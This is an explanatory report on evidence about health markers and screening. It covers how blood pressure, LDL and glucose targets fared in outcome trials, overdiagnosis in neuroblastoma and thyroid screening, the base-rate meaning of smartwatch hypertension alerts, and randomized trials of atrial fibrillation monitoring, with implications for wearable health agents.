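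SPRINT also ended early, after a median of 3.26 years, but this time because the lower target was clearly better. In the lower-target group, 155 people had died, compared with 210 in the other group. The death rate was 27% lower, and the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, was 25% lower. But fainting, abnormally low blood pressure and acute kidney injury were more common with the lower target. Among people who began without chronic kidney disease, 3.8% of the lower-target group had a large fall in estimated kidney function, compared with 1.1% of the other group. Because the researchers had counted deaths as well as these harms, doctors could weigh the lower death rate against them.

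Even blood pressure is not a reliable guide to health outcomes in every group of patients. In an earlier trial that compared the same two targets in people with type 2 diabetes, those assigned the lower target had fewer strokes but a similar overall rate of major cardiovascular events.

The evidence for LDL cholesterol, which builds up in artery walls, comes from many more trials. Most of them tested statins, drugs that lower LDL. *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol (2010)* combined data from 170,000 participants in 26 trials. In the trials that compared a stronger statin regimen with a weaker one, the stronger one lowered LDL by a further 0.51 mmol/L and reduced major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by a further 15%.

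Silverman and colleagues analyzed 49 trials with 312,175 people to see whether it mattered how a treatment lowered LDL, according to a 2 Minute Medicine summary. For each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL, the risk of major vascular events fell by 23% with statins and 25% with other treatments. At the statin rate, a fall of 0.51 mmol/L should reduce events by about 12%, close to the 15% observed with stronger regimens. An earlier set of analyses found a smaller effect on deaths, with about 10% fewer from any cause per 1 mmol/L.

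### What separated the successes from the failures

The table puts the four large trials on one scale.

| Trial | Marker in the treated group | Change in deaths per 1,000 patients | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | At least 80% fewer extra beats before randomization | +48 | 10 months |
| NICE-SUGAR | Average glucose of 115 mg/dL, compared with 144 | +26 | 90 days |
| ACCORD | HbA1c of 6.4%, compared with 7.5% | +10 | 3.5 years |
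| SPRINT | Systolic pressure of 121 mm Hg, compared with 136 | −12 | 3.3 years |

Whether a treatment succeeded may depend more on how far its target was from the nearest danger than on how moderate the target was. In SPRINT, the more aggressive target gave the better result, and stronger statin regimens also did better than weaker ones. In NICE-SUGAR, however, the bottom of the target range was 81 mg/dL, only slightly above the danger level of about 70 mg/dL, so a small overdose of insulin could take a patient from the target range into danger.

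The LDL evidence is more convincing than the glucose evidence because researchers tested different LDL treatments in separate trials and found nearly the same benefit per unit of LDL reduction. If the effects that bypass LDL (the c in the earlier formula) were large, treatments with different side effects should have given different benefits for the same fall in LDL. The similar benefits suggest that these effects were small for all the treatments. The number of drug classes doesn't explain the difference either, since ACCORD's doctors also used many classes of glucose drug, often in combination.

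This reasoning covers only treatments that resemble those in the trials. Silverman and colleagues, quoted in Healio (2016), suggested that other treatments might bring the same relative benefit, especially if they work mainly by increasing the number of LDL receptors, which remove LDL from the blood. They did not extend this to every way of lowering LDL.

SPRINT's doctors also had better evidence about their drugs than CAST's did. Earlier trials had shown that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks, and the protocol encouraged doctors to use the drug classes with the strongest evidence of preventing them. When CAST began, nobody knew whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduced the risk of death.

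### How often markers mislead, and the cost of waiting

A developer cannot use these trials to estimate how likely an untested marker, such as a new sleep score, is to mislead. CAST became famous because its result was unexpected, and researchers rarely pay for a large outcome trial unless a marker already looks promising. Systematic comparisons are more useful for judging a single marker, but their results vary. The LDL trials agree closely, whereas the effect of intensive glucose control on deaths ranged from a 7% fall in ADVANCE to a 22% rise in ACCORD.

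Insisting on clinical outcomes may also make patients wait years for a treatment that works. SPRINT enrolled its first participant in November 2010 and ended its blood pressure treatment in August 2015. If doctors had trusted the marker and adopted the lower target in 2010, some of their patients would probably have lived longer. But doctors had trusted a marker when they prescribed encainide and flecainide, and CAST revealed the harm about two years after it began enrolling patients.

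How long to wait therefore depends on the existing evidence. If a new drug lowers LDL through the LDL receptor, there is a good case for relying on the marker while an outcome trial runs. The case is much weaker for a new marker, or for a familiar marker that a treatment changes in an unfamiliar way.

### What carries over to wearable metrics

Blood pressure has the best evidence of any wearable metric, but SPRINT's staff averaged three cuff readings from a seated patient, so the trial doesn't show that treating a trend estimated by a watch would have the same benefit. Researchers have also run outcome trials of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, for atrial fibrillation detected by a device. Three other popular metrics have much less support.

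**Heart rate variability** is the variation in the time between heartbeats. Low variability is a risk factor for death after a heart attack. In *Traditional and Nonlinear HRV and Mortality*, Stein, Domitrovich and colleagues studied it in 740 recordings of CAST patients before treatment, 70 of whom died during about a year of follow-up. Frequent extra beats were also a risk factor for death in these patients, but suppressing them with drugs did not reduce deaths.

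Stein also obtained recordings from before and during drug treatment for 734 CAST patients, to examine how changes in heart rate variability related to survival. This can show whether the two are correlated, but not whether raising variability prolongs life, because the drugs had other effects and doctors had chosen them to suppress extra heartbeats. No trial appears to have tested whether a treatment intended to raise heart rate variability reduces deaths or heart attacks.

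Measurement is another problem. PhysioNet, which hosts Stein's data, warns that a single missed beat produces an interval about twice as long as the correct one. Analysts checked and edited the CAST recordings by hand, but a watch has to handle missed beats automatically. If its software fills them in, some of the intervals used to calculate the metric are estimates.

**Sleep scores** are harder to test because each company combines its own measurements with its own formula. Researchers do not appear to have run a trial that deliberately raised a commercial sleep score and then measured heart attacks, accidents or deaths. The results of such a trial might not apply to another company's score, or to the same score after its formula changed. However, some clinical outcomes of poor sleep are quick and cheap to measure. Researchers could ask people how tired they feel during the day, ideally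 without showing them their scores, and find out within weeks whether an app's advice helps.

**Glucose variability in people without diabetes** means the rises and falls that a glucose sensor records, mostly after meals. No trial appears to have reduced these swings in healthy people and measured clinical outcomes. About 80% of the patients in NICE-SUGAR had no history of diabetes, and the trial found no sign that tight control affected them differently from patients with diabetes. But the trial's patients were critically ill and receiving insulin, so the result is almost no evidence about a healthy person whose glucose rises after lunch. Someone who replaced bread and fruit with butter and cheese would probably have smaller swings but could also have higher LDL, a marker supported by far better evidence.

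Outcome trials of these metrics would need to be very large, because most wearers are healthy. SPRINT's planners wanted 9,250 participants to detect a 20% reduction in major cardiovascular events, expecting 2.2% of the standard group to have one each year. If only 0.2% of a ring's wearers had one each year, a five-year trial would need about 94,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the same relative reduction. That is less than 2% of Oura's six million members, so a company of its size could probably find enough participants.

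## What screening studies show about overdiagnosis and false alarms

CAST, ACCORD and SPRINT tested treatments in people doctors already knew were at risk. A health agent often acts earlier, by telling people who feel well that they may have a disease. The closest precedent in medicine is screening, the testing of people without symptoms. Even an accurate screening test can do more harm than good if most of the disease it finds would never have caused problems.

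### How epidemiologists estimate overdiagnosis

Salvatore Vaccarella of the International Agency for Research on Cancer told The Hospitalist that nobody can identify individual overdiagnosed patients, so epidemiologists look for signs of overdiagnosis in population data. One sign is a rise in diagnoses without a change in deaths, which probably means that most of the extra tumours were harmless. Deaths should rise too if the cancer were becoming more common, unless treatment improved at the same pace, and they should fall if doctors were finding dangerous tumours earlier and curing them.

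A comparison with an unscreened group gives stronger evidence. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so the screened group should have more cases at first and fewer later. Suppose two equal groups would each have 100 cases over ten years without screening, 50 in each half of the decade. Screening one group during the first five years raises its count for that period to 80. If all 30 extra cases were diagnoses made early, that group should have only 20 cases in the second half. If it has 30, its total is 110, and ten people received a diagnosis they would otherwise never have had. Researchers who stopped counting after five years would have counted all 30 extra cases as overdiagnosis.

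Survival after diagnosis is a poor guide to whether screening works, because screening can lengthen it without helping anyone. Suppose a man has a cancer that causes symptoms at 67 and kills him at 70, whatever his doctors do. If they find it at 67, he survives for three years. If a screening test finds it at 62, he survives for eight years and counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

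Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours spend longer in the stage when a test can find them. Suppose that 100 fast and 100 slow tumours become detectable each year, and that a fast one causes symptoms after one year and a slow one after four. On any given day, a test could find 100 fast tumours and 400 slow ones, so 80% of the tumours found in a single round of screening are slow. If 90% of patients with slow tumours and 30% of those with fast ones survive, survival is 78% in the group found by screening and 60% among patients diagnosed after symptoms appear, even if early detection makes no difference to anybody.

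A tumour that never causes symptoms remains detectable until the person dies of something else. *Size Increment During Surveillance in Papillary Thyroid Cancer* therefore describes detecting such tumours as a severe form of length bias. Counting deaths per 100,000 people, whether or not they were diagnosed, avoids this bias.

### Neuroblastoma: twice the cases, the same number of deaths

Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, once looked ideal for screening. About 90% of patients have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and about 90% of children whose cancer appears before 18 months recover. Japan began testing infants in Kyoto in 1973 and extended the programme nationwide in the 1980s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that survival among Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began.

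Survival could have risen that much even if screening saved no children. If 17 of 100 patients survive, adding 200 infants whose tumours would have disappeared anyway gives 217 survivors among 300 patients, or 72%. Better treatment may also have contributed. Survival figures alone cannot separate these explanations, so researchers in Canada and Germany compared whole populations.

In Quebec, doctors offered urine tests for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, at three weeks and six months to about 500,000 children born between 1989 and 1994. Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, explains that the province had to advertise the test heavily, which would have contaminated the control group in a randomized trial. The investigators therefore compared Quebec with unscreened regions that had 2.4 million births. They expected 54.5 cases in Quebec and found 118.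 If screening had only found the same cases sooner, fewer children would have been diagnosed after their first birthday, but that number did not fall. Woods, Gao and colleagues (2002), in *Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma*, found that screening had not reduced deaths nine years after it began.

German researchers screened children for neuroblastoma at about one year of age, in case an earlier Canadian study had screened them too young. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) compared six German states that offered the test with ten that did not.

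| Result per 100,000 children | Screened | Control states |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that had spread widely (stage 4) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Deaths from neuroblastoma | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Schilling and colleagues estimated overdiagnosis at 7 cases per 100,000 screened children, with a plausible range of 4.6 to 9.2. Screening had detected 149 tumours in 1,475,773 children, or about 10 per 100,000, so roughly two in three of these diagnoses did not benefit the child. The deaths showed length bias, as only 3 of the 149 children found by screening had died, compared with 14 of the 55 who tested negative and developed the cancer later. Woods explains that the dangerous tumours often grew too fast for a test to catch or did not release the chemicals it looked for. In the final results, after at least ten years, deaths were still about equal in the screening and control groups.

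False positives were a separate problem. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*, only 8.4% of the German children who tested positive had the cancer, or about 11 false alarms for each real case. Doctors usually followed the children with false positives for a long time before they could tell the parents there was no cancer.

Japan stopped its national neuroblastoma screening programme in 2003. *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality* notes that Japanese studies had given inconsistent results. A few looked favourable. In Osaka, for example, deaths among children under five were lower after laboratories adopted a more precise urine test than before screening began. But *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months* reports that deaths were also lower after screening ended, so the test was probably not the reason. The results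 from Canada and Germany agree closely.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, did not include the thyroid. But clinics offered cheap neck ultrasounds, and many healthy people had one. Health-tracking watches and rings are also spreading through sales rather than a public health decision.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, examined the records of 5,796 patients. Between 1999 and 2008, the rate of new thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people, but deaths from the disease barely changed. Tumours smaller than 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase in diagnoses, and the median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm.

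The increase later reversed. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, which adjusts for age separately, puts the rate at 115.0 per 100,000 in 2012 and 63.5 in 2015, after a public debate about overdiagnosis. Deaths stayed level throughout. Fewer scans could explain why the rate of new cancers nearly halved in three years, while a pollutant or a change in diet is very unlikely to have had that effect so quickly. Richer Koreans had more scans, more diagnoses and more complications from surgery, while poorer Koreans had a higher death rate.

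Most of these diagnoses led to an operation. Surgeons removed the whole thyroid in 66% of the 434,228 patients studied in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), and part of it in another 24%. Most people who have this surgery need replacement hormone for life. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Korean operations, after which 11% of patients had underactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

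Estimates of the share of thyroid cancers that are overdiagnosed are high but vary with the method. HospiMedica's *Root Cause of Thyroid Cancer Epidemic Due to Overdiagnosis* reports estimates published in 2016 of about 90% for women and 70% for men in South Korea, and 70–80% for women and 45% for men in the United States. The researchers compared actual diagnoses with the number expected from earlier age patterns. Francis, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer*, criticize that method for assuming that older people are never overdiagnosed. They instead simulated the growth of individual tumours and estimated that 72–94% of American cases of papillary thyroid cancer, the most common type, were overdiagnosed between 1991 and 2019.

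They based their lower figure on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that, without early treatment, every tumour confined to the neck would have spread to distant organs immediately. But they also counted everyone who would have died of something else as overdiagnosed. Some of those people's tumours could have grown large enough to affect their voice or swallowing without killing them, so the share of tumours that would never have caused harm is probably lower.

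Other researchers doubt that detection explains the whole rise. In *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, Druszcz, Łapińska and colleagues (2026) point out that large and advanced tumours have also become more common in some countries, and that obesity raises the risk. Both observations suggest some real increase. However, the analysis they cite on obesity found only a 16% higher risk, which cannot explain a sixfold rise. Francis and colleagues allowed for a true increase of up to 3% a year, and their estimates hardly changed.

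Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that Korean doctors now miss dangerous cancers. Among patients diagnosed in 2013, thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 a year, but among those diagnosed in 2018 it killed 2.70. Part of this rise would occur even if no additional person died, because when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average. Diagnoses fell by about 45% from their peak, which could raise the death rate 1.8-fold, compared with the observed 3.6-fold rise. The 2018 patients also had less than two years of follow-up, a period in which people with very advanced cancer are most likely to die. Earlier studies found that deaths in the Korean population as a whole continued to fall, so there is little sign that fewer scans caused widespread harm, although some high-risk patients may have been harmed.

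### Hypertension alerts and the base rate

In a validation study, Apple (2025) compared its watch's hypertension alerts with a month of home cuff readings from 1,863 people who had no diagnosis of high blood pressure. The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people whose readings averaged at least 130/80 mm Hg, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It gave no alert to 1,179 of the other 1,278, a specificity of 92.3%.

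These figures do not tell a wearer what an alert means, because the answer also depends on how common undiagnosed hypertension is among similar people. The formula is:

chance of hypertension after an alert = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania took the prevalence from a national survey of American adults, as the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) reports. It was 14% among eligible people under 30 and 45% among those aged 60 or over. For 1,000 people in each group, the calculation gives:

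| | Under 30 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| People with undiagnosed hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Correct alerts | 58 | 185 |
| False alerts | 66 | 42 |
| Chance of hypertension after an alert | 47% | 81% |
| People with hypertension who get no alert | 82 | 265 |
| Chance of hypertension without an alert | 9% | 34% |

According to the published results, an alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right for a 25-year-old, while a 65-year-old without an alert still has a one-in-three chance of hypertension. An agent that has its user's age could explain the same alert differently to each of them.

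Across the whole eligible population, about 69% of people who receive an alert have hypertension, MedTech Dive reports. Apple (2025) expected to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in the first year. If the American percentages apply, a million correct alerts would come with about 450,000 false ones, and about 1.4 million wearers with hypertension would get no alert. These figures are projections, and the American researchers applied one sensitivity and one specificity to every age group, although Apple had found that the watch detects more hypertension, and raises more false alarms, in older people.

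A false alert of this kind is fairly easy to correct, because a cuff can show within days whether the person has hypertension. In Apple's study, 53 of the 99 people with false alerts had blood pressure above normal but just below the hypertension limit, so the alert may have helped some of them. Overdiagnosis is harder to rule out. Of the 241 people with correct alerts, 90 had only the milder stage of hypertension. SPRINT found a benefit in older people at high cardiovascular risk, which is weak evidence for giving drugs to a healthy 25-year-old with a reading slightly over the limit.

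### What happens when a device checks twenty things

A hypertension alert is one metric among many. Suppose an agent monitors 20 independent metrics, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every month. Over a year the agent makes 240 checks, so:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99^240 ≈ 91%

The average user would receive 2.4 false alarms a year. To reduce a user's chance of having any false alarm in a year to 10%, developers would have to cut each metric's monthly false-alarm rate to about 1 in 2,300. With the same sensors, this would require stricter alarm thresholds, which would miss more disease.

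Real metrics are not independent, since a cold or a late night can change heart rate, skin temperature and breathing together. If the 20 metrics behaved like five independent groups, the yearly chance of a false alarm would fall to 45%, and if all 20 always moved together, it would be 11%. The average would still be 2.4 alarms per user, because fewer people would have alarms but each of them would receive several at once. Two independent metrics would both give false alarms in only one month in 10,000, but a shared cause could raise that to one month in 100. An agent that treated alarms with a shared cause as separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident that something was wrong.

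False alarms can also recur in the same people. If Apple's 7.7% false alarm rate applied independently to each 30-day period, about 85% of people without hypertension would receive a false alert within two years. Innolitics' summary of the feature's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration gives a two-year specificity of 86.4%. If that figure counts everyone who ever received a false alert, only about 14% did. The watch probably misreads the same people's blood vessels month after month, so repeating the test on them adds little information.

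Personal baselines, which compare users with their own usual readings, should reduce this kind of repetition. Suppose the limit for resting heart rate were 85 beats per minute. A healthy person who always rests at 88 would trigger it every month, while someone whose rate jumped from 50 to 65 during an infection never would. A personal baseline corrects both errors, but it responds to temporary changes, which everyone has, so the false alarms spread over more people. If developers still allowed each metric a 1% monthly false alarm rate, the total would remain 2.4 per user, and the chance of at least one could move back towards 91%. A personal baseline may also miss a disease that began before the person started wearing the device, since someone who has had high blood pressure for ten years would have a stable baseline.

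### The P100 dispute

Investigators in the P100 study collected billions of data points from 108 people without symptoms and gave them health coaching. They reported that risk factors had improved and presented the project as an example of "scientific wellness". Green, Haase and Spalletta (2025) describe the argument that followed in *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence*, and their account leans towards the critics.

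Vogt and colleagues objected that the study had no control group, ran for a short time and measured risk factors rather than illness. They also noted that all 108 participants had learned that they had a risk factor or a "predisease" such as prediabetes, and warned that this could turn healthy people into patients. The investigators replied that they had offered "actionable possibilities" for improving health, not medical diagnoses or treatment, so discussing medical harms was irrelevant. They said the uncertainty about long-term benefit was a reason for longer and larger studies, and planned one with 100,000 people through their company, Arivale.

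The objection about the missing control group is still valid. People with an unusually high result on one test tend to have a lower one next time even without coaching, because the first result was partly luck, as was the score of the best-scoring bedtime routine. A study of 100,000 people would have the same flaw unless some of them went without the programme.

The finding that everyone had something wrong reveals little about the participants' health. If 100 independent tests each flag 5% of healthy people, 99.4% of healthy people will have at least one flag, and there is about an even chance that everyone in a group of 108 will. The finding also does not establish that all the participants were overdiagnosed, since some people with prediabetes develop diabetes and might benefit from a warning, though the study could not measure how many.

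The investigators' distinction between wellness and medicine holds as long as the advice is to walk more or eat better, which carries little risk, but it fails once a flag leads to further tests or drugs. Green and colleagues mention statins and blood thinners as possible consequences, and one of the Danish general practitioners they interviewed described heart rate notifications from watches as "unauthorized screening". A service that combines a sensor, an AI adviser and a prescribing doctor makes it easy to go from a flag to a prescription.

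Green and colleagues object mainly to companies selling a test to the public before researchers know whether it helps, and to researchers then using the buyers to find out. North American doctors faced the same choice in the 1980s, when some called for screening every newborn for neuroblastoma without waiting for a controlled study. Investigators in Quebec ran their study first, and Woods cites an estimate that this spared 9,200 children in the United States and Canada unnecessary treatment between 1989 and 2002, and another 5,000 a false positive.

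## Randomized trials of continuous heart-rhythm monitoring

Researchers have compared clinical outcomes with and without wearables most thoroughly for heart-rhythm monitoring. The Quebec team tested neuroblastoma screening in the same way. In atrial fibrillation (AF), the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so clots can form there, travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs prevent most of these strokes in patients whose AF a doctor has diagnosed in the ordinary way. But AF often comes and goes without symptoms, and in roughly a quarter of patients the first sign is a stroke.

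Finding AF sooner should therefore prevent strokes. For that to happen, a sensor has to detect the AF, a doctor has to prescribe an anticoagulant, the patient has to take it, and the AF has to be of a kind that would have caused a stroke without treatment.

### What watches detect

According to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, the Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 people in eight months and monitored them for a median of 117 days. The Apple Watch notified 2,161 of them (0.52%) of an irregular pulse. Those people could have a video consultation and receive an ECG patch by post, to wear for up to a week. Only 450 returned a patch with usable data, and 153 of these patches (34%) showed atrial fibrillation.

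The study is better known for another figure, 84%, which the review treats as the share of notifications that were correct. That figure covers only notifications that arrived while the wearer had a patch on, when investigators could compare the two devices at the same moment. The 34% probably underestimates the share of notified people who had AF, because the patch arrived after the alert and AF may have stopped by then. About four in five notified people returned no usable patch, so the true share is unknown.

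The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021) reports that 3.2% of Apple Heart Study participants aged 65 or over received a notification. But most participants in the early watch studies were younger, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025), and younger people have few strokes to prevent. The Apple Heart Study also had no control group, so it could not show whether the notifications benefited participants.

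*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports on EQUAL, a trial in which researchers at two Dutch centres randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to standard care. The researchers found atrial fibrillation (AF) in 21 of the 219 people with a watch (9.6%) and 5 of the 218 without one (2.3%). Twelve of the 21 had no symptoms, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026), so most of the additional cases were ones the patients could not feel. Two people in each group (0.9%) had major cardiac events, far too few for a comparison.

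EQUAL counted any confirmed episode of at least 30 seconds as AF, but watches miss many short episodes. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses Find-AF 2 Watch, which tested two smartwatches on patients with a recent ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery. Both could detect AF, but their sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the device. Missing short episodes is a serious weakness only if those episodes cause strokes.

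### Trials that counted strokes

The LOOP trial used a recorder implanted under the skin of the chest, which monitors heart rhythm more thoroughly than any watch. Danish researchers enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 or over with at least one other risk factor for stroke, gave a quarter of them the recorder and followed everyone for about five years. They recommended an anticoagulant whenever the recorder showed an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or longer. In their 2021 results, 29.7% of the monitored group had started an anticoagulant, compared with 13.1% of the control group.

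Strokes or clots that blocked arteries elsewhere in the body affected 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the control group. Chance could easily have produced this one-fifth reduction, which is based on only 67 events in the monitored group, though a real reduction of that size would be important. Chance could also explain the difference in major bleeding, which affected 4.3% of the monitored group and 3.5% of the control group.

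The recorders, which were meant to help prevent strokes by detecting AF, also revealed slow heart rhythms in people without symptoms. *Clinical outcomes of atrial fibrillation screening* (Langén, Winstén and colleagues, 2025) notes that these findings may have led doctors to implant unnecessary pacemakers. The monitored patients did not faint or die suddenly any less often than the others.

Two later trials used an adhesive ECG patch that people wore for 14 days. GUARD-AF, published in 2024, was supposed to include about 52,000 people aged 70 or over, but the COVID-19 pandemic ended recruitment at 11,905. In AMALFI, published in 2025, British researchers posted patches to half of 5,040 older people with a raised risk of stroke, and 84% of the recipients wore and returned them.

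| Trial | AF diagnosed, screened group | AF diagnosed, control group | Stroke ratio (95% range) | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 31.8% | 12.2% | 0.80 (0.61–1.05) | 5.4 years |
| GUARD-AF | 5.0% | 3.3% | 1.10 (0.69–1.75) | 1.3 years |
| AMALFI | 6.8% | 5.4% | 1.08 (0.76–1.53) | 2.5 years |

A ratio below 1 means fewer strokes in the screened group. LOOP's ratio also includes clots elsewhere in the body. All three ranges include 1, so none of the trials showed a reduction, but each range is too wide to rule out a useful reduction. GUARD-AF's range runs from 31% fewer strokes to 75% more.

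All of these trials used medical devices rather than consumer watches. Heartline, run with Johnson & Johnson and Apple, was designed to test a consumer watch. It enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over and assigned three-quarters of them to an Apple Watch and the rest to no watch. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* said the investigators would present the results at a cardiology meeting in late March 2026. Searches of news sites and the medical literature up to early December 2026 found no outcome results, although the investigators may have presented them.

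The Heartline researchers have published papers on recruitment and engagement. *The Heartline Experience* (2025) reports that 86% of participants were still using the study's app at least once a week after two years, helped by reminders, health education and reward points. This figure does not measure strokes. *Direct-to-Participant Enrollment in a Virtual Trial* (Hills, Korjian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93% of the participants who gave demographic details were White and that everyone needed an iPhone to join. People like these may have fewer strokes than other Americans their age.

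A favourable result from Heartline might still be inconclusive. Suppose that 2% of the control group had a stroke within two years and that the watch reduced strokes by 7%. The ratio would be about 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 1.11, which includes 1 (no effect). Precision would be lower for new diagnoses, because some participants already had AF when they enrolled.

### Pooling the trials

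Combining trials narrows the range, and the combined evidence favours screening more than any single trial does. Langén and colleagues searched for randomized trials of AF screening in October 2024 and found seven, with 76,458 participants whose average age was about 76. The six trials that counted strokes gave a combined ratio of 0.932 (95% range 0.873 to 0.996), or about 7% fewer strokes and other artery-blocking clots with screening.

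This rounds to 0.93 (0.87–1.00). The "six-trial" result and the "seven-trial" review both fit the description of this one analysis, but someone adding up the evidence could easily mistake them for two separate findings that support each other. The figure also covers more than ischaemic stroke, because Langén and colleagues accepted trial counts that included bleeding in the brain and brief attacks that leave no lasting damage.

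A 7% reduction in strokes would matter because many strokes leave people disabled. Langén and colleagues assumed that 10% of 75-year-olds have a stroke within ten years, and calculated that screening 148 of them would prevent one stroke, or about 6,800 per million people screened. The number who must be screened to prevent one stroke is very uncertain, and could be anywhere from 79 to 2,501. But major bleeding and deaths were almost equal in the screened and control groups, so the trials show little sign of a large harm. European guidelines already advise doctors to consider screening everyone over 75, and people over 65 who have other risk factors.

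The estimate has moved closer to 1 as trials have accumulated. *Atrial fibrillation screening for stroke prevention* cites an earlier analysis of four trials, published by February 2022, which put the ratio at 0.91. AMALFI appeared too late for Langén and colleagues to include. Combining its result with theirs, weighted by precision, gives a ratio of about 0.94, with a range whose upper end is almost exactly 1. When Langén and colleagues left out LOOP and kept only non-invasive methods, the ratio was also 0.94, with a range from 0.88 to 1.01. This is not statistically significant, but the estimate hardly changed, so the result does not show that implanted recorders work and patches do not.

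The two Swedish STROKESTOP trials had 57,480 participants between them and dominate the pooled result. Researchers invited people aged 75 or 76 to record their heart rhythm with a hand-held ECG, usually twice a day for two weeks. In the second trial, people with low levels of a blood marker of heart strain made only one recording. The invited and control groups ended up using anticoagulants at similar rates. If screening prevented strokes by getting more people treated for AF, the invited groups should have used clearly more of these drugs.

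Langén and colleagues suggest that the invitation may have helped. The control groups were not told about the study, whereas an invited person might have gone to a doctor and had high blood pressure, cholesterol or diabetes treated. If so, the invitation, rather than the ECG, reduced strokes, and a letter offering a blood pressure check might have worked as well. Anticoagulant use was similar in the invited and control groups, which would also explain why bleeding did not increase.

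Low participation works in the opposite direction. *Atrial fibrillation screening for stroke prevention* distinguishes trials that randomize people who have already agreed to take part from trials that randomize invitations, as STROKESTOP did. Only about half of the people invited to the first STROKESTOP trial took part. If screening reduced their strokes by 14% and did nothing for the rest, and both halves had the same initial risk, the average reduction would be 7%. But the participants were healthier than those who stayed away, so correcting for participation means multiplying the estimate by more than two. Even after this correction, the benefit could have come from the ECG or from the visit to a doctor.

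Unpublished results could reduce the pooled estimate further. Screening did not increase AF diagnoses in VITAL-AF, another trial with more than 30,000 participants, but its stroke counts were still unpublished when Langén and colleagues wrote.

### Treating AF that only a device has found

Screening trials test whether monitoring and the treatment that follows it prevent strokes. Two other trials tested only the treatment. They randomly assigned people who already had subclinical AF, meaning AF that only a device had detected, to receive an anticoagulant or not. The participants' pacemakers or other implanted devices had recorded AF episodes of at least six minutes.

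NOAH-AFNET 6 (2023) compared the anticoagulant edoxaban with a placebo, plus aspirin for placebo patients who had another reason to take it. ARTESiA (2023) compared the anticoagulant apixaban with aspirin and enrolled only people whose longest episode had lasted 24 hours or less.

| | NOAH-AFNET 6 | ARTESiA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,536 | 4,012 |
| Median longest episode | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
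| Strokes per 100 people a year, anticoagulant | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Strokes per 100 people a year, comparison group | 1.1 | 1.24 |
| Major bleeds per 100 people a year, anticoagulant | 2.1 | 1.71 |
| Major bleeds per 100 people a year, comparison group | 1.0 | 0.94 |

NOAH-AFNET 6's stroke figures cover ischaemic strokes, while ARTESiA's cover all strokes, plus clots elsewhere in the arteries. ARTESiA's bleeding figures count only people who were still taking their assigned drug.

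The stroke results of ARTESiA and NOAH-AFNET 6 are compatible, although news reports often presented the trials as contradictory. ARTESiA found a clear 37% reduction in strokes. NOAH-AFNET 6 did not find a clear reduction, but its sponsors stopped it early, after a median of 21 months, when the two groups together had had only about 50 ischaemic strokes. They stopped it partly because edoxaban was causing harm and partly because the trial seemed unlikely to show a benefit. A pooled analysis of both trials by McIntyre and colleagues found 32% fewer ischaemic strokes with an anticoagulant, but also 62% more major bleeding.

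These rates largely explain why so much extra detection brought so little benefit. Early trials of warfarin, an older anticoagulant, enrolled patients diagnosed with AF without continuous monitoring. In a 1994 pooled analysis of those trials, 4.5% of untreated patients had a stroke each year, compared with 1.4% of treated patients. Treating 100 such patients for a year prevented about three strokes, compared with about half a stroke for 100 people like those in ARTESiA. The risk of bleeding is much the same whether or not the AF was dangerous.

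Other treatments, rather than the devices, explain part of this gap. Many of ARTESiA's comparison patients took aspirin, which prevents some strokes, and doctors now treat blood pressure and cholesterol better than they did in the 1980s. Langén and colleagues note that the risk of stroke before treatment has fallen even among people newly diagnosed with ordinary AF. A health agent calibrated on old stroke rates would therefore overstate the benefit of an AF alert, even with a perfect sensor.

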